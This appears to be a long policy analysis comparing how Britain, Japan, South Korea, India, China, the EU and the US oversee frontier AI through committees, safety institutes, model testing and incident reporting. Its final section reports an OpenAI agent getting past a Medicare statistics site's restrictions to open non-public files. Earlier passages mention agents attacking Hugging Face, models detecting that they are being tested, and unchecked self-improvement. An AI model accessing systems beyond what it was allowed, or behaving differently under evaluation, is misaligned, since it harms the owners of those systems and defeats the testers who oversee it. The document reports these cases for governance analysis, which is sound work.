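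The directors drew on three years of AISI's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations, according to a summary by the business publication Inc. Russia. At Anthropic, Claude models did the main part of 26% of research tasks under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic had not yet recorded AI developing a new model fully autonomously. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

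These increases are striking, but they measure activity better than progress, since six days of agents' work might contain one good idea or none. The letter also included an estimate that OpenAI's use of agents in September cost about twice as much as its researchers' pay, excluding their shares in the company. That estimate used the prices OpenAI charges customers, which are presumably higher than its own costs. De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged that much of the data came from the developers' internal assessments. They added that shortages of computing power and training data, and AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, could slow progress.

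Their argument also holds if automation is only partial. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems. Errors that those systems miss could then affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some, so governments could learn about a dangerous capability late. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a Politico report, the directors warned that signs of self-improvement might appear only after it had begun.

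They wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", and they knew of no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. This was the basis for the tentative warning that Burnham relayed to MPs.

The planned response was much milder than the problem described. AISI planned to propose voluntary industry standards within weeks, covering the monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management. At present, developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often can't check whether they stay within their own limits. A voluntary standard would give outsiders something to check developers against, but developers could still refuse them access.

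In AISI's defence, it can draft a standard in weeks, while ministers would need far longer to pass an Act, and they could still turn a good standard into law later. The Prime Minister's Office said AISI would publish details of international standards for discussion before the G20 group of large economies met in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on keeping AI under human control.

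### The AI Cabinet Committee

Burnham announced the AI Cabinet Committee to the same MPs on 30 November. He will chair it, and its purpose is "to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* says the committee will oversee the government's work on the technology.

The announcement named no members apart from Burnham. It did not include terms of reference (the short official statement of what a committee may consider), identify a secretariat, or say how often ministers would meet. Nor did it explain how the committee would work with the AI Taskforce or whether AISI's directors would attend. The taskforce would be a natural choice to prepare the committee's papers because it sits in the office that serves the Prime Minister and Cabinet, but it would often have to assess its own proposals, and a secretariat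 should assess a department's proposals impartially.

The 10 September 2026 version of the Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership* (2021) helps to show what the new committee adds. It lists eight committees, none for AI or science. The National Security Council could discuss an AI-assisted attack by a foreign state, its resilience committee could discuss protecting hospitals, and COBR, the emergency committee, could manage the response to an attack. A warning about how AI companies do their research did not obviously belong to any of them.

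The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was not a listed member of any of the eight committees, although chairs could invite him. The Chancellor of the Exchequer and the Minister for the Cabinet Office each sat on six. A Prime Minister short of time might fill the AI committee with the same few senior ministers. That would give it plenty of authority, but it might leave out the health and business secretaries, who were listed only on the resilience committee. Leaving them out would be a mistake, because hospitals buy AI systems and much of DSIT's work went to the business department.

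The government's latest Budget put another £500 million towards frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. These purposes belong to different ministers, who will each want a share. Dividing the money through the committee would let Burnham weigh the testing of models against the repair of hospital networks. This is the committee's first good chance to coordinate ministers' work, and it will lose that chance if they settle their shares separately with the Treasury.

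Burnham already chaired the committees on the economy, national security, nuclear deterrence and Europe, so an AI committee would be at least his fifth. A Prime Minister who chairs a committee can settle disagreements between ministers immediately. But meetings may have to wait until he is free, and if an AI committee meets only twice a year, it will always be discussing the previous generation of models.

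### The National Science and Technology Council

Britain has tried a committee like this before. In 2021, Boris Johnson set up the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet committee that he chaired, with a new office to support it. It dealt with research and technology as a whole, and the Prime Minister's authority was meant to get departments to share priorities.

In August 2022 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee reported on the government's plan to make Britain a "science superpower". The committee found many public bodies with unclear or seemingly overlapping responsibilities, and complained that the council and its office had added to their number. It was often hard to tell who was accountable for a policy, especially for delivering it. By September 2026 the council was no longer on the list of cabinet committees.

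The AI committee has a narrower subject, which should help, and an institute that can bring it new evidence. But Burnham has also created several overlapping bodies in a short time. The AI Taskforce drives strategy, Narayan splits his post between the Cabinet Office and the business department, and AISI advises all of them. The Lords' complaint would apply again unless the committee records which minister must deliver each decision.

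### Whether ministers know enough

The obvious objection to a committee of ministers is that ministers don't understand AI. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Politico's Andrew McDonald calls Narayan the government's "highest-profile (only?) AI-understander". Head Topics' *Andy Burnham Establishes AI Cabinet Committee Amid Security Concerns* mentions unnamed observers who would prefer a group of technical experts with the power to intervene in AI development.

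Burnham partly concedes the point about himself. He told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had. He replies that Narayan has greatly improved his colleagues' understanding over the past few months. There is no independent way to check this, and the government's understanding would suffer if Narayan changed jobs.

Ministers need to know what to ask about an evaluation, even if they cannot run one themselves. A minister who hears that a model passed AISI's tests should ask whether the model could detect that it was being tested, which is a realistic concern after OpenClaw. AISI's directors could prompt such questions if they attended the committee's meetings.

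### A warning without a bill

Others object that the committee has little to enforce. The government has announced no bill on frontier AI. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers essential services, data centres and managed IT providers, but does not regulate how developers build models. It also does not currently cover government services. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, ministers promised an amendment committing them to review whether it should.

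Burnham has asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain "shouldn't need their permission" and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. In a letter published by UK Parliament, the chair of the Commons science committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

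The government has held that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own fields. According to Westminster Brief, Keir Starmer's government told the House of Lords in January 2026 that AISI's findings would inform those regulators. This approach works reasonably well when a bank uses a model to approve loans, because a financial regulator already supervises the bank, but it works badly for the danger in AISI's letter, which arises inside a developer's laboratory before anyone has bought the product.

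In a letter of 23 September to the chair of the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) said the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Ministers have reason to wait, because the technology is changing quickly, most of the leading developers are American, and a badly written Act could lead those developers to withhold models from AISI without making anyone safer. Burnham also hopes an international agreement will bind companies that would be hard to regulate under British law.

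But waiting is risky if the warning signs may appear only after self-improvement has begun, because Parliament would then be starting on a bill when it already needed a law in force. One of the four principles Burnham wants the G20 to accept is that independent experts can check how developers manage their risks. He would have a stronger case abroad if British law required such checks.

### Metcalfe's scale and the five questions

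Before the committee existed, some of Britain's coordination on AI was already around step 5 of Metcalfe's scale, where departments look for agreement. AISI formed a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence ministry's scientists. Britain lacked a regular place to settle arguments between departments, which is step 6. The AI Taskforce is aiming for steps 8 and 9, which are common priorities and a single strategy.

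The committee can provide this because its decisions bind ministers, unlike those of America's Super Intelligence Force. It could also reach step 7, for example by barring departments from using a model that AISI has not tested. The committee was days old in early December, so all of this describes its powers rather than its record.

| Question about steering | The British answer |
|---|---|
| Who sets the agenda? | Ministers set the outer limits, as Kyle did in 2025. AISI chooses risks within them after consulting others. Burnham will control the committee's agenda. |
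| Who appoints and dismisses the technical head? | The government. No published rule protects AISI's directors from dismissal. |
| Who decides what to do about a finding? | Ministers decide what the government does. The developer usually decides whether to release the model. |
| Who publishes the findings? | AISI publishes many of its own results, but its letter came out at the Prime Minister's request. |
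| Who can overrule the advice? | Ministers can, and they need not say so, because the committee's discussions are secret. |

AISI's position depends heavily on the Prime Minister's goodwill. Burnham moved it to another department within days of taking office, and a successor could move it again or replace its directors. Burnham currently wants people to hear its warnings, but his support would be harder to sustain if AISI wrote a letter criticising a policy he had already announced or a model he had invited hospitals to use. A standing rule letting AISI's directors publish their advice to the committee after a short delay, with dangerous details removed, would make AISI less dependent on who is Prime Minister.

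Parliament could also ask the directors what they had advised, but one committee has had trouble arranging a meeting. The committee, which was investigating AI and the workforce, asked to meet AISI in July 2026 and got no confirmation until September. AISI then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. In its complaint, which UK Parliament published, the committee asked for a new date in a week when Parliament was sitting.

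## Councils in Japan, South Korea, India, China and the European Union

Andy Burnham and Donald Trump could each close their AI committee without legislative approval. Japan and South Korea have established theirs by law, China's are part of the ruling Communist Party, and the European Union's are based on a regulation that applies in all 27 member states. India set up its group by ministerial decision, so its legal basis is closer to those in Britain and the United States. A firm legal basis might help a body last longer, give it duties it must carry out, or give it power over ministries and companies, but a law can easily do one of these without the others.

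### Japan's headquarters of ministers

Japan's AI Promotion Act (in English translation, Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025) creates an Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters under the Cabinet. The Prime Minister chairs it, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies, and all other ministers are members. These provisions took effect on 1 September 2025, according to the Cabinet Office.

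Under Article 18, the government must have a basic plan for AI. The headquarters drafts the plan, and the Prime Minister takes the draft to the Cabinet and publishes the result "without delay". Any change to the plan follows the same procedure.

All the ministers belong to the headquarters, so the same people approve the plan twice. The Japanese Prime Minister's Office recorded that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's headquarters settled the draft of the second plan on 10 July 2026. The Cabinet adopted it four days later, according to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan’s Second AI Basic Plan* (2026). The second approval commits every ministry, because it is a Cabinet decision. Japanese cabinets decide unanimously by convention, so a prime minister must persuade or dismiss any minister who objects.

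The headquarters can do less on its own. Article 25 lets it request documents, opinions, explanations and other cooperation from the heads of ministries and public bodies, but provides no penalty for refusing. Few ministries would ignore a request from the Prime Minister, but they might provide little information in response.

The Act is even weaker towards companies. Article 16 directs the government to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give guidance and advice. Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with the government's measures, but there is no fine for failing to do so.

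The second plan, from Japan's Cabinet Office (2026), lists tasks with the ministries responsible for each, and usually marks the lead ministry with a double circle. For defence against AI-assisted cyberattacks, the Cabinet Secretariat leads and eleven other ministries and agencies take part. This makes it fairly easy to see who is accountable if a task isn't done. Many tasks also name unspecified "relevant ministries and agencies", so a reluctant ministry could say that such a task isn't its responsibility.

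One of the headquarters' tasks is to collect information about incidents, technical trends and evaluations from across government. It will then encourage ministries to "voluntarily inspect and review" their own rules. The headquarters therefore relies on persuasion for some of its work, even though it has a statutory basis, is chaired by the Prime Minister and includes every minister.

### Japan's safety institute and the plan to give the law teeth

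The AI Promotion Act does not mention Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government founded in 2024. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations take part in its work. Its secretariat is housed in the IPA, a public information-technology agency that the economy ministry and the Digital Agency oversee. Having so many participants makes it easy for ministries to hear about the institute's work, but less clear which minister would argue for its budget.

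Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* reports that the institute had only about 30 staff in December 2025, when a draft of the first plan called for "immediately" doubling them. The second plan calls for more technical recruits and for the institute to evaluate frontier models for threats to national security. It also requires a mechanism, led by the Cabinet Office, for feeding evaluation results into ministries' rules and operations. The institute's connection to ministers therefore comes from a plan that the Cabinet revises about once a year, which helps while ministers want a stronger institute but leaves it vulnerable if they lose interest.

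Takaichi told the July meeting that the government would review the AI Promotion Act so that it could evaluate high-performance AI. *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026), a news report by 日本時事新聞, describes a working group's outline of 18 November that would require providers of highly capable AI, including foreign providers, to take safety measures and report to the state. The requirement would cover models that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive terrorism. An earlier draft, which 日本時事新聞 also covered, would let the government make recommendations and then issue orders.

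Penalties would apply only to companies that ignore the reporting duty or an order. A company would not be fined just because its model contributed to an attack. This is a sensible place to begin, because officials can prove that a report is missing far more easily than that a safeguard was inadequate. But much depends on who decides that a safeguard is bad enough to justify an order, and a small institute may struggle to supply the evidence.

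On 27 November a government AI strategy panel outlined the draft bill, which the government hoped to submit soon to the Diet, Japan's parliament, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*. The existing Act had given Japan a headquarters and a plan, but ministers needed new legislation to gain power over developers.

Even with the Act in place, the Cabinet created another committee on 20 October, the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council, to spread the use of AI across society. The Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI and digital reform co-chair it. 春夏冬 (2026), in *政府、AI・デジタル改革推進会議を設置*, counted 13 ministerial seats on the council, filled by eight people because several ministers hold more than one post.

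The council's work overlaps with that of the headquarters. At its first meeting, which the Japanese Prime Minister's Office also recorded, the Chief Cabinet Secretary asked a minister to continue reviewing the AI Promotion Act and strengthen the safety institute. He postponed the council's other AI governance work until the new year, putting three priorities for adopting AI first. It would be awkward if a council whose main purpose is to spread AI determined how quickly the law on dangerous models develops.

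### South Korea's president, committee and ministry

South Korea's AI Basic Act is broader than Japan's because it both creates the coordination body and regulates companies. The National Assembly combined 19 bills into the Act and passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

According to the law firm Shin & Kim, South Korea's President chairs the national AI committee, and most of its members come from the private sector. The committee began work in September 2024, before it had a statutory basis. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, calls the committee a "control tower" for national policy.

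Under the Act, the science minister draws up a master plan for AI every three years, and the committee decides on it. The committee can also make recommendations on safety and ethics to public bodies and companies. It has more authority than an advisory council, and having the president as chair can make ministries take it seriously, but it does not inspect or fine anyone.

The committee's private-sector majority brings in people who know the industry, but there is a risk that they will go easy on it. Article 9 of the Act, in the text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025), addresses this risk by providing for the exclusion, challenge and recusal of members. Someone from an AI developer could therefore have to withdraw when the committee discusses a matter that affects their employer. Such rules work well for a decision about one company, but less well for a general policy that every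 developer wants to weaken.

The science ministry carries out the Act. It can inspect companies, order corrections and fine those that refuse to cooperate, though it has promised a one-year grace period before the first fines. The Act caps fines at 30 million won (about $20,000), a small sum for a frontier developer, but an order to stop or correct a practice could cost the developer far more.

Much of the law concerns what companies use AI for. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, in an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the assessment of school pupils as a high-impact use. For the largest models, Article 32 adds duties to identify and reduce risks, monitor incidents and send the results to the ministry. The enforcement decree limits this group to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing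 operations that also meet further conditions. A computing threshold is easy to check, but it could miss a smaller model with dangerous skills.

Article 12 gives South Korea's AI Safety Institute a statutory basis, which Japan's institute lacks. The Korean institute opened in November 2024 inside ETRI, a public electronics research institute. It studies risks and develops methods for testing models, while the ministry decides whether a company has broken the law. This partly separates testing from fines, so companies have less reason to avoid the testers.

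The drafting of the detailed rules shows the committee's limits. When the ministry reported its draft to the committee on 8 September 2025, the draft already included the principle of "minimum necessary regulation" and the delay before fines, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The ministry had done most of the policy work by then. A committee that has outside members and is chaired by a president is poorly suited to drafting rules, but it could have asked for options before the ministry settled on one.

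### India's group, experts and institute

India's AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, recommended a governance group to coordinate ministries, an expert committee to advise it, and an AI safety institute. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) summarises them as putting innovation ahead of restraint.

India's IT ministry set up the AI Governance and Economic Group on 13 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group* (2026). "Economic" had been added to the group's name, and its tasks had expanded too. Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body to Steer National Strategy* (2026) lists the study of emerging risks and gaps in the law alongside forecasts of job losses and a ten-year plan for using AI. IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance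 and Economic Group*, an official account, says India needed a top-level body to make its AI policy coherent.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, chairs the group. He also runs the railways and information ministries, so AI is one of many demands on his time. Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* names the other members, who include the government's chief scientific and economic advisers and the top civil servants of several departments. Apart from Vaishnaw and his deputy, a junior minister, the members are officials rather than politicians. If the finance ministry disagreed with Vaishnaw, its official could report the dispute to the finance minister, but only the Cabinet or the Prime Minister could settle it.

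The group also has to sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", according to whether India has the data, skills and laws for them. The scheme could help a health ministry decide whether to buy a diagnostic tool. It is less useful for frontier oversight, because the same model could be labelled "deploy" for advising farmers and "defer" for marking exams, and ministers could not tell from either label whether criminals could use the model to hack a bank.

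*Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the group's members do not include the central bank, the competition commission, the data protection board, or the telecoms and securities regulators. Yet according to the official statement, the group is expected to coordinate policy across regulators. In the government's defence, a regulator may find it harder to stay independent of a minister who chairs a group it belongs to. Inviting regulators to speak without making them members would provide most of the benefit of including them. The central bank, unlike the group, can already give orders to banks that use AI.

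The expert committee followed within days. News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, says its members come from academic research, industry and digital policy. They include two directors or professors from the Indian Institutes of Technology and representatives of industry associations such as Nasscom. The IT ministry's top civil servant heads the committee and also sits on the group it advises, so the professors' objections to a ministry plan have to pass through the official responsible for it.

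The group and the expert committee therefore exist, but the safety institute's role is less clear. Vaishnaw announced it in January 2025, before the guidelines came out, as a network of universities and research bodies. Such a network can do good research on bias or Indian languages without its own laboratory, but testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities would require access to unreleased models and secure computers. The group's official technical adviser is the expert committee, not the institute.

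India's main decision so far is to reconsider whether it needs an AI law. Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, reported Vaishnaw's promise on 9 October. On 23 October he said that AI's risks now justified legislation, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), but the paper had not yet been released. Months earlier, the government had said that it did not need a law covering all sectors. The change fits the group's task of finding gaps in the law, but Vaishnaw both chairs the group and leads the ministry, so outsiders can't tell whether the group or the ministry persuaded him.

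### China's party commissions

Chinese ministries belong to the State Council, the country's cabinet, but the Communist Party's leaders rank above it. The Party coordinates major policies through central commissions, which are small groups of senior leaders. It also controls the appointment of ministers, so a minister who resists a commission is resisting the people who decide his next job. This gives the commissions their authority without any statute.

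One of the two commissions that matter most for AI is the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which took its present form in 2018 and is headed by Xi Jinping, the leader of the Chinese Communist Party. According to the State Council's list of institutions from that year, the commission's office and the Cyberspace Administration of China are one organisation with two names. Its staff prepare the commission's decisions under the first name and regulate companies under the second. By comparison, the secretariat of a British cabinet committee writes the minutes but cannot order a company to take a chatbot offline.

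The Chinese Communist Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission in March 2023, as part of a plan to reorganise party and state bodies. The science ministry serves as the office of the commission, which sits above it. The plan also moved some of the ministry's routine work, such as managing agricultural research programmes, to other departments.

These arrangements leave responsibility for AI divided among several bodies. Seven government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which came into force on 15 August 2023. The seven included the cyberspace regulator, the economic planners, and the ministries responsible for education, science, industry and the police. Issuing a joint text required the kind of agreement Metcalfe put at step 5, but the seven had a common superior who could push them towards it.

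Article 17 of the measures requires a service that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors. Officials can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a serious breach. But Article 2 exempts AI that an organisation develops without offering it to the public in China, so the measures do not cover a dangerous model that a developer keeps inside its laboratory, although other Chinese laws might.

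The 2023 plan kept a national advisory committee on science and technology and made it report to the new commission. It also moved the national science ethics committee from the State Council's control to the commission's. The scientists on both committees are therefore close to the highest decision-makers, but they have no separate body to turn to if those leaders reject their advice.

At a lower level, the standards committee TC260 turns policy into tests. Under its February 2024 document, companies were to prepare at least 2,000 questions for checking what a chatbot writes. In a random sample of at least 1,000, at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. Forbidden content included incitement against the state, discrimination and violations of people's rights. A company can use such a test to check whether its chatbot will give answers the authorities object to, but the test is much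 less informative about whether a model could design a pathogen or escape from a sandbox.

Officials have since paid more attention to those dangers. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group of about two dozen people, heard a lecture on AI from the computer scientist Zheng Nanning. At the session, Xi called for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. That September, a second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework discussed the loss of human control at greater length. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties.

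The party model has an advantage in speed, because leaders who agree on a danger can direct ministries, regulators and state companies at once. It can also spread a mistake quickly, and a scientist who thinks Xi's commission has misjudged a risk can't count on a newspaper, court or opposition party to take up the case. The commissions publish little about their meetings, so most of their known output is rules that the cyberspace regulator and ministries issue under their own names.

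### The European Union's office with powers

In the other four jurisdictions, a committee of politicians ranks above the technical staff. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives most of the power over general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to the European Commission, the Union's executive, to exercise through its AI Office. The Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of the South Korean threshold.

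Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise developers' duties for these models. A case could develop as follows:

1. The AI Office asks a developer for documents and other information under Article 91.
2. If these are not enough, or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
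3. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. If the developer does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101.

The maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began.

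The AI Board is the body that most resembles a coordination committee. Each member state sends one representative, and one of them chairs the meetings. The AI Office provides the secretariat and attends without a vote. Under Article 66, the Board advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the law consistently. It can't veto an evaluation or a fine, so a government that wants to protect its national champion has to persuade the Commission.

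The Act creates a panel of independent scientific experts, which can have up to 60 members under the Commission's rules of March 2025. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union or meets the conditions for the stricter rules. The alert must give reasons and describe the facts. After informing the Board, the Commission may use its powers to investigate.

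The word "may" leaves the Commission free to do nothing. The panel can still start the process without waiting for a minister's question, which SAGE's scientists could not always do during the pandemic. The process would be stronger if the Commission had to publish its reasons for not acting on an alert, with sensitive details removed.

Developers also have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which can therefore receive warnings from outside scientists and the companies themselves.

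On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the Board jointly found that a voluntary code of practice was an adequate way for developers to show that they complied with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The American accord is also voluntary, but it has no binding law behind it.

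Developers may be less open with the AI Office's engineers because the office both tests models and helps to enforce the law. The office is also part of the Commission department that promotes Europe's digital industries. Its staff are not independent of politics, since commissioners take the formal decisions and must also consider trade with the United States, where most of the developers are based. A company can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

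The treaties also limit the Union's role by leaving national security to the member states, and Article 2 of the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The AI Office can investigate whether a commercial model helps people build weapons, but it has no authority over a defence ministry's use of a model for its own operations. The Union still depends on its 27 member governments to coordinate with each other on such uses.

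### What survives a change of leader

South Korea is a small test of whether a statute protects a coordination body. Yoon Suk Yeol's government launched the national committee in 2024. Parliament impeached Yoon that December, the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and Lee Jae Myung became president in June. The committee survived, but Lee reorganised it, and parliament amended the AI Basic Act to match in December 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*). The amended Act calls the committee the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). Parliament changed companies' duties less than it changed the committee, leaving the disputed rules on penalties as they were.

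Japan's headquarters also outlasted a prime minister. Shigeru Ishiba's government set it up, and Takaichi inherited it seven weeks later. The headquarters' statutory basis looks more valuable given what happened to a digital reform council from 2023, which the Cabinet abolished when it created its new AI and digital reform council in October 2026. Ministers could do this in a day because no Act protected the older council, but they would need the Diet's consent to abolish the headquarters.

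Joe Biden's AI council, which had no statute, lasted only until Trump's first day in office. Three cases are limited evidence, and a president who dislikes a statutory committee can stop attending. But Japan is required to have a plan, so someone would notice such neglect when the plan became out of date.

In the European Union, new commissioners can change the AI Office's priorities or leave it short of staff, but they cannot remove the Commission's powers over developers unless the member states and the European Parliament change the law. China's commissions depend much more on the leader, who can rearrange them through a party decision. Xi has strengthened them since he took power, so nobody knows how they would fare under a successor with different priorities.

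The table compares these bodies with the American and British ones.

| Body | Legal basis | Chair | Technical body | Power to bind | Known output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: AI Strategic Headquarters | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Prime Minister | AI Safety Institute, which the Act does not mention | Ministries, once the Cabinet adopts its plan; no power over companies | Guidelines in December 2025; drafts of two basic plans |
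| South Korea: national AI strategy council | AI Basic Act, amended in 2026 | President | AI Safety Institute, under Article 12 | Decides on the master plan; the science ministry enforces the law against companies | Received the draft enforcement rules in September 2025 |
| India: AI Governance and Economic Group | IT ministry's decision, April 2026 | IT minister | Expert committee; the safety institute is a separate network | None of its own over ministries, regulators or companies | Plans for a legal framework |
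| China: Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Party decision, 2018 | Xi Jinping | Standards committee TC260 | Ministries, through party authority; its office regulates companies as a state agency | Mostly unpublished; its office issues rules with ministries |
| China: Central Science and Technology Commission | Party and state reform plan, 2023 | Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, according to state media | Advisory and ethics committees | Ministries, through party authority | Mostly unpublished |
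| European Union: AI Board | AI Act, 2024 | A member state's representative | AI Office and scientific panel | None; the Commission can restrict models and fine developers | Joint approval of the code of practice, August 2025 |
| United States: Super Intelligence Force | President's announcement and a charter, October 2026 | Director of National Intelligence | Commerce testing centre and the NSA | None over agencies or developers | A risk study under way; report due in February 2027 |
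| United Kingdom: AI Cabinet Committee | Prime Minister's decision, November 2026 | Prime Minister | AI Security Institute | Ministers, through collective responsibility; no power over developers | None published by early December 2026 |

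## How model tests and incident reports reach ministers

Even a coordination body with a firm legal basis learns about a dangerous model only if someone tells it. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* divides the people involved into finders, who discover what a model can do; coordinators, who collect and sort the reports; and defenders, who can act on them. A finder could be the developer, a government testing institute or an independent researcher.

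A test result or incident report can get lost at any step on the way to a minister.

| Step | Possible failure | What ministers miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer gives testers a model. | No access | Any independent check on the developer's claims |
| The testers examine it. | Late access | A warning early enough to affect the release |
| The testers tell other departments. | Classification | The views of officials who lack clearance to read the results |
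| The developer finds an incident. | No duty to report | The incident itself, perhaps for months |
| Officials summarise it for ministers. | Loss of meaning | The reason the incident matters |

A health department can't tell hospitals to repair a flaw if the finding is classified and nobody in the department is allowed to know about it. The testers can often avoid this problem by writing a second version of the finding that contains only the repair instructions.

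*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that some American state laws restrict the sharing of what states learn about companies' internal use of AI. A warning could therefore stay in a state agency that can do little about it and never reach federal officials with more power.

### British testers and American models

Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI in September 2026, as Henry de Zoete told a parliamentary committee. Anthropic explained that only a set of American organisations had access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

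On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes Politico's sources as a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. It is not certain that the request is why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

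The American official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official adds in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either American reviewers had already finished reviewing it or the policy had exceptions.

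The Americans may understandably want to repair their own networks first, but British hospitals and banks run much of the same software and would lose time to make their own repairs. The Americans would also lose the benefit of a second team of testers, who may find a danger that the first team missed.

The White House apparently reversed its position within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Daily Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again share models with AISI before release. Donald Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately comment.

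That month Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", according to The Indian Express. Gemini is a Google model, while the reported American request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not name the other models, so the public still could not tell whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. He was confident about access but said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

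AISI could tell Britain's AI Cabinet Committee which leading models it has not tested. Otherwise ministers may assume an untested model is safe because they have heard nothing bad about it.

### The Medicare breach

The agency Services Australia runs a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past the site's restrictions and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament.

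| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens the files. | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach. | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia. | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email. | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, tell Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the site offline. | 89 |
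| 17 September | The agency briefs advisers to Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister. | 91 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach. | 93 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it. | 97 |

The agent got in early on 19 June, Australian time, so by Australian dates OpenAI took 83 days to tell the government.

The longest delay, 55 days, came before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. Its security team found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Better monitoring might have shortened this delay, but a stricter reporting deadline would not have. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to write the email, which is much harder to excuse.

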